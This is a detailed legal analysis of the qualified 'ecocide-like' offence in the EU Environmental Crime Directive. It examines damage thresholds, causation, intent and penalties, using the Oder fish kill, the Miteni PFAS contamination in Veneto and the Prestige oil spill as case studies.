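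Courts cannot apply the Directive's new offences to events in 2022, but the same facts could arise again. Anyone who discharged wastewater without a required permit would have acted unlawfully, and would have committed an underlying offence if the discharge was intentional and likely to do substantial damage. For a qualified offence, the prosecutor would also have to link that discharge to the catastrophe. If most of the salt came from the mines' authorised outlets and little came from the illegal pipes, the clearest breaches of the law did not cause the bloom.

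The most important evidence about the mines would be records of how much salt each one released in late July and early August. A mine that exceeded its limits could not rely on its permit. Free and colleagues recommended comparing the 23,500 tonnes of additional salt with the permitted and identified discharges in the river basin. If those discharges could not explain the surge, someone had probably released salt illegally.

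If every mine kept within the limits in its permit, the case would depend on whether the permits were in manifest breach of the law. NIK's finding about the ordinance is the best evidence for the prosecution, because a limit on chloride is a substantive requirement and a court can easily compare it with the permit's limit. The defence would ask whether the law allowed exceptions for mine water. If the authority had validly applied such an exception, the permit's higher limit would not have breached the ordinance.

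A prosecutor could also argue that the permits breached EU law on water and nature protection. On 29 April 2026, the Commission opened infringement proceedings against Poland on related grounds. According to the text of the decision in EUbusiness' *April 2026 EU infringements package* (2026), Poland authorised saline mine discharges "despite their acknowledged negative impact on the water status". The word "acknowledged" would help a prosecutor because it suggests that the harm was known. But opening proceedings is only the first formal step in a case against the state, and it does not establish that any mine's permit was unlawful. A mine operator could also argue that the breach was not obvious, since the Commission took almost four years to allege it.

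The duty to keep permits up to date would not necessarily help either. According to the European Commission's *November infringements package* (2025), Polish law does not require periodic reviews for all permitted activities affecting water, and does not explicitly require authorities to update a permit when it puts environmental objectives at risk. If no law required a mine to seek an update, the mine did not act unlawfully by relying on an old permit.

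Some of the responsibility lies with public bodies, which the Directive does not require states to prosecute. NIK's *Golden alga*, an audit of 20 public bodies, examined how the state prepared for and responded to the crisis. The news site Notes from Poland (2026) summarises the findings as years of negligence and poor decisions. In 2024, a new government's climate ministry reported former officials to prosecutors, but for allegedly mismanaging money for river monitoring.

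More than 100 tonnes of fish died in the Oder basin in 2024. A lawyer for the environmental group ClientEarth told Polish media in April 2026 that the mines were discharging saline water as before. The government says no golden algae entered the river in the summer of 2025, and it plans to cut summer salinity by 59% in Lower Silesia and 14% in Upper Silesia. Mine operators now know what salt can do to the Oder, so after another fish kill a prosecutor would find it easier to prove that they had accepted the risk. That knowledge would not make a discharge unlawful if the operator had complied with a valid permit and every other environmental rule.

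## The damage that makes an offence qualified

Once a prosecutor has proved an intentional underlying offence, the damage it caused determines whether it is also a qualified offence. Both tests in Article 3(3) cover damage that is widespread, substantial, and either irreversible or long-lasting. Only such damage meets the test in Article 3(3)(b), which concerns the quality of air, soil and water. The test in Article 3(3)(a), which concerns ecosystems and protected habitats, can also be met by their destruction.

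Neither test covers harm to people, so an illegal discharge that poisons a town's water supply for a week and kills dozens of residents is not a qualified offence, although the deaths trigger a separate and higher penalty. Article 3(3)(b) covers the quality of water but not its quantity. If a company drains an aquifer through illegal wells, a prosecutor would have to use Article 3(3)(a) and prove damage to an ecosystem that depends on the water, such as a wetland.

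The wording of Article 3(3)(a) is unclear in two places. It requires an ecosystem to be "of considerable size or environmental value", and "considerable" must apply to value as well as size, since every ecosystem has some value and the condition would otherwise exclude nothing. It is less clear how "widespread" applies to a small protected habitat. If the word refers to an absolute area, damage to a five-hectare bog can never be widespread, and only destroying the bog would make the offence qualified. If it refers to the share of the habitat affected, damage across all five hectares would be enough.

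### Defined and undefined terms

The Environmental Crime Directive defines "ecosystem" and "habitat within a protected site", but none of the words that describe the damage. An ecosystem is a community of plants, animals, fungi and microorganisms that interacts with its non-living surroundings as a functional unit. The definition includes "species populations", so poachers who wipe out a region's lynx might be destroying an ecosystem if a court finds that the population had considerable environmental value. A beehive, an anthill or a tree stump is too small to count as an ecosystem, according to recital 13.

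A site counts as protected only if it has that status under the EU's directives on birds and habitats, so a national park outside that system does not qualify. The habitat must also be one for which the site is protected, so a pond in a site protected only for its dry grassland falls outside the definition.

Article 3(6) lists four factors for assessing whether damage is "substantial": the baseline condition of the environment, how long the damage lasts, its extent and its reversibility. Courts must consider one or more of them where relevant. They add little for qualified offences because three of them overlap with the separate requirements that the damage be widespread and either irreversible or long-lasting. Only the baseline adds something new. A defendant can argue that a river was already so polluted that little further damage was possible, while a prosecutor can reply that its poor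 condition made it more vulnerable.

Article 3(6) also applies only to certain underlying offences, and it does not mention Article 3(3). It omits pollution from ships, among other offences, because that offence requires only some deterioration in water quality or damage to the marine environment. If an illegal discharge from a tanker devastates a coast, the Directive does not oblige the court to consider any particular factors when deciding whether the damage was substantial. The court may still use the four factors in Article 3(6).

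Under recital 13, "substantial damage" should be read broadly to include harm to ecosystem functions and to the services nature provides, such as drinking water. However, this recital is about the threshold for underlying offences. Under recital 25, the lists of factors are non-exhaustive and should not make prosecution excessively difficult. A court could therefore also consider the cost of restoration, which Article 3(8) mentions only for deciding whether a quantity of waste or wildlife is negligible.

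Writing about the 2023 political deal, Chiocchetti and Tremblay of the Institute for European Environmental Policy criticised the lack of a definition of "environmental damage". They hoped regular updates to the list of offences would help fill the gap. Updates could bring more conduct within the Directive, but they would not specify how bad the damage must be.

### Proposals for measurable thresholds

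The Working Group on the National Criminalisation of Ecocide gives the most detailed drafting advice in its *Manual for a National Criminalisation of Ecocide* (2025), hosted by the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles. The fifteen contributors include prosecutors, academics and environmental lawyers. Lammert van Raan, who introduced an ecocide bill as a Dutch member of parliament, chaired the group. Under the Manual's two options, legislators can either copy the Directive's words and leave them to the courts, perhaps with fictitious examples in the explanatory memorandum, or define the words in the statute. The group advises states to clarify the words in one way or another.

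The manual suggests using the definitions of "widespread" and "long-term" written by the panel that drafted the 2021 definition of ecocide. Damage is widespread if it extends beyond a limited geographic area, crosses a state border, or affects an entire ecosystem, an entire species or a large number of people. This would resolve the doubt about the five-hectare bog, since damage to the whole bog would affect an entire ecosystem. Damage is long-term if it is irreversible or if natural recovery cannot repair it "within a reasonable period of time", but the definition does not specify how long that is.

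Legal sources differ widely on how long damage must last. The official understanding attached to the 1976 ENMOD Convention, which bans the hostile use of environmental modification techniques, defines "long-lasting" as a period of months, or about a season. France's ecocide law uses seven years. The commentary on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which protects the environment in war, interprets "long-term" as decades. Damage that lasts five years would meet only the first of these standards.

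If the law sets a fixed minimum number of years, companies know how long damage must last to qualify, but the Working Group notes that the number may be arbitrary and impossible to prove. Critics of the French law also object that it is hard to establish in advance that damage will last seven years. The difficulty depends on the pollutant. Experts can predict with some confidence that a chemical that barely degrades will still be in an aquifer in a decade, but they are much less certain about when fish will return to a river. The manual also suggests writing down how prosecutors and judges should assess duration, which seems more workable than a single number for every kind of damage.

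"Irreversible" raises a similar problem, because some ecosystems that seem lost do recover, but over more than a human lifetime. The manual defines the term to include the disappearance of a species, an ecosystem or a protected habitat, and any "serious change" in the essential characteristics or functions of soils, waters or the atmosphere. A court could observe such a change at trial without having to predict recovery. However, this definition is much broader than the ordinary meaning of "irreversible", since a serious change may well be temporary.

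States may adopt a broader definition than the Directive's, but not a narrower one. A government that defined "long-lasting" as several decades would probably exclude damage that the Directive covers, while one that chose a single season would comply. The longest duration a state may require lies somewhere between the two, and only the Court of Justice can settle the exact limit.

States can also relax the requirement to prove every element. The two-page summary of the manual, *Criminalising Ecocide in EU Member States*, recommends the panel's alternative test, under which substantial damage need only be widespread or lasting. The manual itself, however, warns that this test could label temporary damage as ecocide, and notes that the Directive's stricter test gives polluters a reason to clean up before the damage becomes long-lasting. It also raises the concern that the Directive excludes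 substantial, irreversible damage to a small area. The complete loss of a small protected habitat would still count as destruction, though, which weakens this objection.

### Punishing harm and punishing risk

A qualified offence is a result offence, since Article 3(3) covers only conduct that "causes" the damage, not conduct likely to cause it. Similarly, the list of punishable attempts in Article 4(2) contains only underlying offences, although Article 4(1) requires states to punish anyone who incites or assists a qualified offence.

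If a haulier sets out to illegally empty a tanker of toxic solvent into a large lake, the Directive's requirements depend on the outcome.

| Outcome | Offence the Directive requires | Minimum maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Police stop the haulier at the shore | Attempted illegal discharge | No figure set |
| The solvent enters the lake, but crews contain it | Discharge likely to cause substantial damage | Five years |
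| Many fish die, but the lake recovers within months | Discharge that caused substantial damage | Five years |
| The lake's ecosystem is destroyed | Qualified offence | Eight years |

Article 4(2) also omits the offence of significantly damaging a habitat in a protected site, so if police stop a developer's bulldozers at the edge of a protected dune, the Directive does not require the state to punish the attempt at all. The Working Group suggests that prosecutors could charge polluters who have not yet caused harm with attempt, but for the qualified offence this will work only where national law goes further than the Directive.

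Lawmakers have sound reasons to reserve the heaviest penalties for harm that has occurred. A court can inspect a dead lake, but experts may disagree about how likely a lake was to die. The manual adds that proportionality, a general principle of European law, suggests a milder punishment for taking a risk than for causing damage. It also notes that the public may more readily accept a term as grave as "ecocide" if the law applies it only to disasters that have happened.

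The main objection to requiring damage is that environmental law exists to prevent it. A long prison sentence does not bring back an extinct species or clean an aquifer, and the worst damage may appear only after decades. Requiring damage also raises the problem that philosophers call moral luck. Two plant operators might release the same amount of the same toxin on the same day, one into a river swollen by rain and the other into a river shrunk by drought. The second operator might destroy an ecosystem and so commit a qualified offence while the first does not, though both were equally reckless. Criminal law accepts this kind of luck elsewhere, for example by distinguishing murder from attempted murder, but it usually treats attempted murder as a very serious crime too.

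This criticism overstates the problem, because prosecutors can charge many of the underlying offences before any harm occurs. The Directive's weakness is that it does not grade risks by severity, so it does not require a higher maximum penalty for a company that nearly destroys a large lake than for one that nearly does substantial damage to a stream.

The manual's two-stage model would address this. A state would create one offence of exposing the environment to a serious risk of disaster and another, with a higher maximum sentence, of causing the disaster. The Working Group advises legislators to specify how large and how immediate the risk must be. The risk offence would be hard to draft, but it would let courts punish a near-catastrophe more severely than an ordinary pollution offence without treating the catastrophe as having occurred.

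### Proving what caused the damage

The Directive does not define "causes", so whether someone's conduct has caused damage depends on national law. The simplest test is whether the damage would have happened without that conduct. This test works well for a single large spill but badly for pollution from many sources.

Suppose ten factories each illegally release one tonne of a toxin into a lake, and its ecosystem collapses once the total reaches six tonnes. If any one factory had released nothing, the other nine tonnes would still have destroyed the ecosystem, so on the simple test no factory caused the collapse. If the ecosystem collapsed only at ten tonnes, every factory would be a cause, although each released the same amount. Courts can avoid such results by asking whether a factory contributed materially to the damage, but the Directive does not require them to. The same facts could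 therefore lead to convictions in one member state and acquittals in another.

The Directive deals directly with combined effects only in Article 3(2)(b), on selling products that break environmental rules. If a manufacturer sells an illegal pesticide to thousands of farmers, the prosecutor does not have to prove which farm's spraying poisoned the groundwater. The Directive has no equivalent rule for adding together the discharges of separate factories.

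An endangerment offence would help with some of these cases. After the Oder disaster, investigators could not establish which discharges had made the river salty enough for the toxic algae. An endangerment offence would instead require them to show that a particular mine's discharge had created a serious risk of a bloom, which they could determine from the amount of salt and the state of the river at the time. Such an offence would be no easier to prove for very small contributions, because each adds almost nothing to the risk.

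Climate damage is the extreme case, because the qualified offence is unlikely to cover it, however severe it is. Article 3(2)(t) makes the illegal release of fluorinated greenhouse gases an underlying offence without proof of harm. To prove the qualified offence, a prosecutor would have to link one company's gas to a specific result, such as the loss of a protected alpine habitat, even though emissions from all over the world had contributed to the warming. It is also unclear whether a gas that warms the planet but is harmless to breathe damages "the quality of air".

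By the time a prosecutor can show that damage is long-lasting, managers may have retired, companies may have closed and limitation periods may have expired. If the prosecutor charges the underlying offence at once, the EU rule against double jeopardy normally prevents a second prosecution for the same acts after a final judgment, even if the damage later proves catastrophic. A prosecutor who wants to charge a qualified offence early has to rely on a forecast of how long the damage will last.

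### Miteni and the groundwater of Veneto

The Miteni chemical plant at Trissino, near Vicenza in north-eastern Italy, polluted groundwater with PFAS, synthetic chemicals that resist heat, grease and water. They are called "forever chemicals" because they are so persistent. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *PFAS Contamination Case in Veneto*, Miteni and its predecessors made PFAS from the late 1960s. In 2013, the regional environmental agency found widespread contamination of groundwater and drinking water in an area with an estimated 350,000 residents.

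An inquiry report published by the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of Italy's parliament, sets out the main charges on which a judge sent the managers to trial in 2021:

- poisoning water intended for human consumption, up to July 2013;
- causing an environmental disaster over the same period, with a plume of contamination spreading across the provinces of Vicenza, Verona and Padua;
- polluting groundwater between May 2015 and November 2018 with two further chemicals, GenX and cC6O4;
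- causing or worsening the company's bankruptcy, partly by leaving environmental liabilities out of its accounts.

On 26 June 2025, the Court of Assize in Vicenza convicted eleven of the fifteen defendants. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that their sentences ranged from two years and eight months to seventeen years and six months, and that a charge of improper waste handling failed because the limitation period had expired. The sentences total 141 years, twenty more than the prosecutors had requested. The court also awarded compensation to more than 300 civil parties, including €58 million to the environment ministry. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it found Mitsubishi Corporation, a former owner of the plant, and the Luxembourg-based International Chemical Investors Group liable for the damage along with the individuals.

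This was a first-instance judgment, and *‘You’re poisoning my child’* (Carnevali, 2025) reported that an appeal was likely. Telenuovo's *Class action per il risarcimento da Pfas e per la bonifica* (2026), which covered a new campaign for compensation and clean-up that November, still cited the 2025 convictions and mentioned no ruling on appeal.

If the same facts arose under a law transposing the Directive, and the prosecutor had already proved an intentional and unlawful discharge, Article 3(3)(b) would be the natural choice because the evidence is about water quality. An aquifer contains microorganisms and may be an ecosystem, but the prosecutor would need ecological evidence as well as chemical measurements to use Article 3(3)(a).

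The damage was probably widespread. AFP's *Italy chemical plant execs jailed for pollution* (2025) puts the contaminated area of drinking water at nearly 200 square kilometres. The indictment gives much smaller figures, at least 26 square kilometres for GenX and at least 75 for cC6O4, but these cover only the charge about pollution after May 2015. A prosecutor who could prove only the GenX pollution would have a harder case, because the Directive does not say whether 26 square kilometres is enough.

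There is strong evidence that the damage was substantial. Hundreds of thousands of people depended on this water, and the loss of a drinking supply is the kind of harm to natural services that recital 13 describes. Carnevali reports that some local children had more than 300 nanograms of PFOA, one of the plant's chemicals, per millilitre of blood. A 2022 report by the US National Academies considered a combined level of seven PFAS below two nanograms per millilitre unlikely to cause harm. Blood tests do not measure water quality, but they help show how badly the water had deteriorated. In 2019, Italy's environmental research institute provisionally estimated the damage at about €80 million.

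The baseline would be the defence's best argument, at least for the later managers. By 2015, the groundwater had already been polluted for decades. A manager who joined the company that year could argue that GenX made a ruined aquifer only slightly worse. The prosecutor could answer that GenX and cC6O4 were additional pollutants that spread to new areas, but would have to measure their effect separately from the older contamination.

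Duration is the easiest element to prove. The contamination came to light in 2013, and twelve years later the soil was still polluted. According to Zazoom's *Pfas la Miteni tra i siti più inquinati d'Europa* (2026), which summarises a report in the Corriere del Veneto, cleaning up the area will take at least eight years, until 2034, and more than €80 million has already been allocated. That is 21 years after the discovery, three times the seven-year French threshold, so the prosecutor would not need to prove that the damage was irreversible.

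The indictment refers to compounds characteristic of the plant's own production, which is better evidence of causation than the Oder investigators had for any single mine. Linking the damage to individuals is harder. The prosecutors accused the managers of contributing to the poisoning "at different times and also independently of one another", through buried waste, poor disposal methods and badly maintained equipment. Because PFAS barely break down, each year's releases added to those already in the ground. This helps to prove that every manager contributed, but not that any one manager's share was catastrophic. National law would again determine whether a contribution is enough.

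Under Article 3(3), the prosecutor would not have to prove that the water made anyone ill, which is often the hardest part of a pollution case. A separate investigation into injuries and three deaths among Miteni's workers was still at the stage of studying the scientific evidence at the time of the Camera dei deputati report. The disaster charge at Vicenza also alleged a danger to public safety, which Article 3(3) does not require. Article 3(3) is more demanding than the Italian charges in other respects. The pollution charge, for example, alleged "significant and measurable" deterioration of the groundwater, which need not be widespread or long-lasting.

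An earlier report from the Camera dei deputati describes site surveys carried out for Miteni between 1999 and 2009, and concludes that the company knew, while Mitsubishi owned it, that its soil and groundwater were contaminated. The authorities did not detect the widespread contamination until 2013, so an endangerment offence would have made little difference before then. If prosecutors had had the surveys, they could have considered charges years earlier, and an endangerment offence would have been the easier one to prove.

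## What the offender must intend

Catastrophic damage turns an underlying offence into a qualified one only if the offender acted intentionally. Under Article 3(1), states must criminalise the conduct in Article 3(2) and 3(3) "where it is intentional". Serious negligence is enough only for the conduct listed in Article 3(4), all of which comes from Article 3(2).

Article 3(4) covers most of the underlying offences. It leaves out projects without development consent, illegal ship recycling, and breaches of the EU's general restrictions on invasive species. States need only punish these three offences when they are intentional.

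The distinction greatly affects the available sentence. The eight-year floor for qualified offences does not apply to a seriously negligent discharge, even one that destroys the ecosystem of a large lake. The Directive sets no sentence figure for such a discharge unless it kills someone.

Recital 27 leaves the meaning of "serious negligence" to national law, interpreted in light of the Court of Justice's case law. In *Intertanko* (2008), the shipping industry's challenge to an EU directive on pollution from ships, the Court described it as an unintentional act or omission that patently breaches a duty of care, which excludes ordinary slips. The person must have been able to comply with that duty, given their knowledge and abilities.

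The recital also lets states apply the standard to only part of an offence. A dealer who sells a falcon almost certainly does so intentionally, but may be seriously negligent in failing to check whether the species is protected. A manager may discharge waste deliberately but be seriously negligent about how likely the discharge is to cause substantial damage.

Some commentary confuses the two tiers. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Ecocide in the Future Through the New EU Environmental Crime Directive* (2025), the Directive goes beyond the expert panel's definition of ecocide because it "expands the mental element to include serious negligence". Serious negligence is enough for most underlying offences, but not for the qualified offences, which are the ones comparable to ecocide. The manual by the Working Group on the National Criminalisation of Ecocide contains a similar error, describing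 Article 3(4) as covering some of the offences in Article 3(3), although a later passage is correct.

### The act and the catastrophe

The qualified offence would be much easier to prove if intent had to cover only the act. As the Working Group observes, environmental harm is usually a by-product of a company's pursuit of profit, so prosecutors can often prove intent for the act but not for the damage. For example, a manager who empties a waste tank into a lake almost always means to release the waste but rarely wants the lake to die.

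The wording of Article 3(3) allows that reading. The paragraph applies if the listed conduct "causes" catastrophic damage, and Article 3(1) uses the word "intentional" to describe the conduct. Taken literally, these provisions would make the manager liable for any catastrophe caused by an intentional and illegal discharge, even if no expert could have foreseen the catastrophe.

Recital 26 suggests otherwise. For intentional offences that cause a death, it offers two ways to understand "intention". The offender may have intended to kill, or may not have wanted anyone to die but accepted that a death was likely and went ahead, "voluntarily and in violation of a particular obligation". The recital extends "the same understanding" to serious injury and to the damage described in Article 3(3).

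Both meanings concern the offender's attitude to the result, so intending only to open the valve satisfies neither. A court can use the recital to resolve the ambiguity in Article 3(3), and recital 27 offers some further support. If a state can base a negligent offence on negligence about the likelihood of damage, the intentional version presumably requires intent on the same point. The better view is therefore that intent must extend to the catastrophe, although accepting that it is likely may be enough.

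The Working Group considers the Directive unclear on this question and urges legislators to settle it in the statute. A state could choose the stricter rule and require intent only for the conduct, because the Directive sets minimum standards.

The second meaning in recital 26 describes conditional intent, which lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. Article 3 does not define intention, so it does not exclude conditional intent, contrary to what internationallaw.blog states. The recital also covers people who refrain from acting. A manager who knows that a dam is likely to fail, has a legal duty to repair it and accepts the risk could have intended the resulting damage in this sense.

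The Working Group claims the opposite, that states must accept at least conditional intent as sufficient. On its reading, a country with a narrower concept of intention would have to broaden it for qualified offences. This goes further than the text, in which the European Parliament and Council wrote that intention "could" have either meaning and that courts should interpret it "in accordance with national law". A state that requires a real intention to cause the damage can rely on the first meaning.

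The Working Group has a good argument from the Directive's purpose. If prosecutors had to show that a company's managers wanted to destroy an ecosystem, they would rarely bring a case, and the Court of Justice generally interprets directives so that they are effective. The Court might eventually rule that a state's narrow definition of intent is inadequate. Until the state changed its law, however, its criminal courts could not use the Directive to convict someone who was not guilty under national law.

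### German, Belgian and French law

German law treats conditional intent as a form of intent. Under section 15 of the German Criminal Code, only intentional conduct is punishable unless the statute expressly covers negligence. The code leaves the definition of intent to the courts, which find conditional intent if the offender recognised that the result was possible and not entirely remote, and approved it or at least came to terms with it. Someone who saw the danger but seriously trusted that nothing would happen acted with "conscious negligence". A vague hope that nothing would happen does not rule out intent.

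Belgian law appears to place more weight on what the offender knew. Under Article 7(2) of the Penal Code that Belgium adopted in February 2024, awareness that criminal consequences are necessary or probable amounts to intent, according to Internationallaw.blog. On that description, a prosecutor would not also have to show that the offender was reconciled to the consequences. The panel's definition of ecocide similarly requires the offender to know that damage is substantially likely.

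Article 121-3 of the French Criminal Code requires an intention to commit the offence for serious and intermediate offences, except where the law allows for lesser fault. French law does not generally treat accepting a risk as intent. It puts the deliberate breach of a particular duty of care or safety in a separate category, as an aggravated form of carelessness. Recital 26 of the Directive also mentions the breach of a "particular obligation", but uses it to describe a kind of intention.

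Suppose a chemical plant's storage tank is nearly full, and emptying it legally would stop production for a week. An engineer warns the manager in writing that if the toxic contents are released into the river, they will probably reach a large wetland downstream and destroy its ecosystem. The manager illegally releases them, and they destroy it. In one version, the manager replies to the engineer, "If we lose the wetland, we lose it." In another, the manager studies the river's flow, decides that the engineer is too pessimistic and sincerely trusts that the water will dilute the toxin.

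The table shows the likely outcomes if each country required intent for the catastrophic damage and applied its general rules on what intent means.

| Manager's attitude | Germany | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the loss of the wetland | Qualified offence | Qualified offence | No qualified offence |
| Knows of the warning but trusts in dilution | No qualified offence | Probably a qualified offence | No qualified offence |

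The second manager's position in Belgium is uncertain. The defence would argue that a person who rejects a warning does not know that damage is probable, and a court might accept this if the manager had good technical reasons for rejecting it. In all three countries, either manager could still be punished for the illegal discharge itself.

A legislature can change these results by drafting the offence differently. Under section 18 of the German code, where a statute sets a heavier penalty for a particular consequence of an offence, the offender need only have been negligent about that consequence. Similarly, under French law, a person who deliberately assaults someone and unintentionally kills them faces a heavier sentence than for the assault alone. A state that drafted its qualified offence this way could convict both managers.

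It is also hard to prove whether someone accepted a risk or trusted that the harm would not happen. Managers rarely write replies as frank as the first one, so courts have to infer their attitudes from evidence such as the strength of the warning, the money saved and any precautions taken. A manager who ordered extra water testing seems more likely to have trusted in dilution than one who told the engineer to delete the warning.

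### Catastrophes caused by carelessness

A post on internationallaw.blog objects that the intent requirement significantly restricts the qualified offence, because ecological disasters are rarely deliberate. Conditional intent partly answers this objection. It covers people who foresee a disaster and decide that the profit is worth it, but not operators who never considered the possibility.

A person can accept a risk only if they are aware of it, so this requirement could reward ignorance. A manager who reads an engineer's warning is in greater legal danger than one who leaves it unopened. Courts can sometimes infer that a person who avoided information already suspected what it contained. A negligence offence addresses the problem more directly because it covers what the manager should have known.

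The Working Group gives two further reasons for extending the offence to negligence. Environmental harm often appears years after the act, when it is difficult to establish what the offender was thinking, and a negligence standard would not require prosecutors to do so. Criminalising negligence would also condemn a serious lack of care for the environment. But the group warns that an ordinary negligence standard might criminalise too much conduct, and suggests serious negligence or "objective recklessness" as a compromise.

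Supporters of the intent requirement reply that the law should reserve its most serious label for the most blameworthy conduct, because criminal punishment expresses blame. Someone who overlooks a corroded valve is less blameworthy than someone who knowingly destroys a wetland to save a week's production, even if the damage is identical. Convicting both of ecocide would be unfair to the person who overlooked the valve, and it might make the term less forceful when applied to people who knowingly cause such damage.

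This argument is strong on the label but weaker on the Directive's structure. States do not have to call a qualified offence ecocide, so they could create a separate offence of negligently causing an environmental catastrophe, with a lower maximum sentence and a plainer name. Homicide law already works this way in most countries. The Directive similarly lowers the ten-year floor for deaths to five years for most of the offences concerned when the offender was seriously negligent. It has no equivalent lower floor for the destruction of an ecosystem. The legislators were entitled to reserve the eight-year floor for intentional offenders, but this does not explain why they set no floor for seriously negligent ones.

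### The *Prestige*

On 13 November 2002, the oil tanker *Prestige* was carrying almost 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil through a storm off north-western Spain. At about 14:10, when the ship was 27.5 miles west of Cape Finisterre, the crew heard a noise like an explosion. A large hole had opened in the starboard side, and the ship soon tilted by 25 to 30 degrees. The master, Apostolos Mangouras, let seawater into ballast tanks to bring it upright, although he knew this would put extraordinary strain on the hull.

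The Spanish authorities ordered the ship away from the coast under tow. Mangouras resisted for about two and a half hours, saying he needed instructions from the owner. The tanker broke in two and sank six days after the hull failed. According to the law firm Pérez-Llorca's *Prestige case* (2014), the ship spilled 63,000 tons of oil, polluted 2,980 kilometres of shoreline and killed an estimated 115,000 to 230,000 seabirds.

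In November 2013, a court in A Coruña acquitted Mangouras and the chief engineer of the environmental charges, and also acquitted Spain's former director of merchant shipping. Mangouras received only a nine-month suspended sentence for disobeying the authorities (DW, *Tanker crew acquitted*, 2013). *Un nuevo despropósito jurídico en el caso Prestige* (Martínez-Buján Pérez, 2017), a commentary by a criminal law professor at A Coruña, reproduces the court's findings. The court found that poor maintenance had weakened the hull, but that the defects were hidden from everyone on board. It concluded that the crew had not acted intentionally and that any carelessness was not grave.

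On 14 January 2016, Spain's Supreme Court reversed the main acquittal and convicted Mangouras of an environmental offence committed through *imprudencia grave*, or gross negligence, aggravated because it caused catastrophic deterioration. He received two years in prison and a fine of €10 a day for twelve months. According to Fox News' *Court gives oil disaster captain 2 year suspended sentence*, the prison term was suspended because Spain suspends sentences of two years or less for first convictions.

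*El Tribunal Supremo acuerda indemnizar a los perjudicados por la catástrofe* (Blasco Hedo, 2016) sets out the Supreme Court's reasons. Mangouras had taken an overloaded, 26-year-old ship with defective equipment and an outdated towing system through dangerous waters in bad weather. His use of seawater had added to the load, and his delay over the tow had increased the risk of pollution. The Court considered his negligence grave because he had departed so far from his duty of care and because the ecosystem was so important.

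English-language reports often describe this as a finding of recklessness, which can suggest a higher degree of fault than the Court found. The Maritime Executive's *Prestige Captain Convicted of Recklessness* (2016) reported that the Court accused Mangouras of sailing the ship "with full knowledge of its weakened structure". That is hard to reconcile with the trial court's finding about hidden defects, because the Supreme Court accepted the trial court's account of the facts. Mangouras did know that the ship was old and that some of its equipment did not work.

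The part of the judgment on compensation can also cause confusion. An international convention on oil pollution protects a ship's master from compensation claims unless he caused the damage intentionally, or "recklessly and with knowledge that such damage would probably result". The Supreme Court held that Mangouras had lost this protection. Blasco Hedo explains that the Court understood the quoted phrase to include gross negligence as well, although it sounds very much like conditional intent. The finding therefore does not show that Mangouras accepted the likelihood of a catastrophe.

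Even the finding of gross negligence is disputed. Martínez-Buján Pérez, drawing heavily on the defence's submissions, argues that the Supreme Court reassessed the master's state of mind without hearing him in person, contrary to the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Chambers' *The Judgement of the Spanish Supreme Court on the Prestige Oil Spill* also expresses serious doubts about the conviction. But the master, Mangouras, lost his challenges before Spain's Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights, according to the summary of the English Court of Appeal's *Kingdom of Spain v. The London Steam-Ship Owners’ Mutual Insurance Association Limited* (2024).

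If a similar spill occurred under a law that copied only the Directive's minimum requirements, the master would probably not be guilty of a qualified offence, because gross negligence would at most amount to an underlying offence. Spanish law went further in 2002, applying the aggravated form to grossly negligent offenders, although the sentence was light.

A prosecutor trying to prove intent would do best to focus on the delay over the tow. By then, Mangouras knew that his damaged tanker was leaking oil and drifting in a storm. Recital 26 covers a person who, in breach of an obligation, refrains from acting. But the prosecutor would have to show that Mangouras had accepted an environmental catastrophe, and his efforts to right the ship suggest that he hoped to save it. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the lost hours made a difference, which the trial court did not accept.

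There might also be no underlying offence. Article 3(2)(i), on pollution from ships, incorporates exceptions in EU law that draw on MARPOL, the main international convention on the subject. These can protect a master when oil escapes because of damage to the ship, provided that he took reasonable precautions afterwards and did not cause the damage either intentionally or recklessly and with knowledge that it would probably occur.

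The evidence against the owner, Mare Shipping, was stronger. The Supreme Court found that the company knew how badly the ship had been maintained and let it sail anyway. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, summarises this as "conscious and deliberate disregard of the serious environmental risks". That comes close to conditional intent, but the Court made the finding to decide whether the owner could limit the compensation it had to pay, and it did not convict any of the company's executives.

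To prove a qualified offence, a prosecutor would normally have to identify an executive who knew about the ship's condition and accepted the likelihood of a disastrous spill, although rules on poor supervision may offer another way to hold the company liable. The oil company Repsol rejected the *Prestige* in 1997 and BP did so in 2000, which would help to show that the ship's managers knew of the danger. The defence could answer that the American Bureau of Shipping, which inspects and certifies vessels, had issued a certificate valid until March 2006. In a German court, an executive who sincerely relied on that certificate would be negligent at most.

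## Penalties and the liability of companies

The practical effect of Article 3(3) depends on the heavier penalties it brings. For prison terms, the Directive sets "minimum maximum" penalties, meaning the lowest maximum sentence that national law may provide. For a qualified offence, this is eight years.

The directive's floor for maximum sentences does not bind the judge in a particular case. In a state with an eight-year maximum, a court could still give someone who destroyed a lake a suspended sentence. According to recital 30, the required maximum need only apply to the most serious forms of an offence. A state can therefore divide illegal discharge into grades and keep a lower maximum for the minor ones.

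### Prison terms

In Article 5, the European Parliament and Council set five floors.

| Offence | Points of Article 3(2) | Minimum maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional offence that causes a death | (a) to (d), (f), (j) to (l), (r) | 10 years |
| Qualified offence | Any | 8 years |
| Seriously negligent offence that causes a death | (a) to (d), (f), (j) to (l) | 5 years |
| Other intentional offence: pollution, waste, dangerous installations, deforestation products | (a) to (l), (p), (s), (t) | 5 years |
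| Other intentional offence: water abstraction, wildlife, habitats, invasive species | (m) to (o), (q), (r) | 3 years |

The directive requires member states to set the maximum prison term for each offence at or above a given number of years. Catastrophic damage raises that number by three for an illegal discharge and by five for destroying a protected habitat, because the ordinary habitat offence starts from a lower number.

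The eight-year figure came late in the negotiations. The November 2023 table from the Council of the EU shows that its working party on criminal law proposed the figure together with the qualified offence. The Parliament's text set a floor of four years for its free-standing offence and left the punishment of the gravest cases to national law. For ordinary offences, the Commission had proposed floors of six and four years. The Council reduced these to five and three, the figures in the adopted Directive.

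In *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203*, Pereira objects that the penalties put people before nature. Article 3(3) protects ecosystems for their own sake, but the highest floor for maximum prison terms, ten years, applies only when a person dies. Pereira argues that offences comparable to ecocide should carry at least the same ten years, and notes that several former Soviet states provide for ten to twenty years. Pereira also criticises the three-year floor for most wildlife and habitat offences on the same grounds, and partly because criminal organisations commit some of them.

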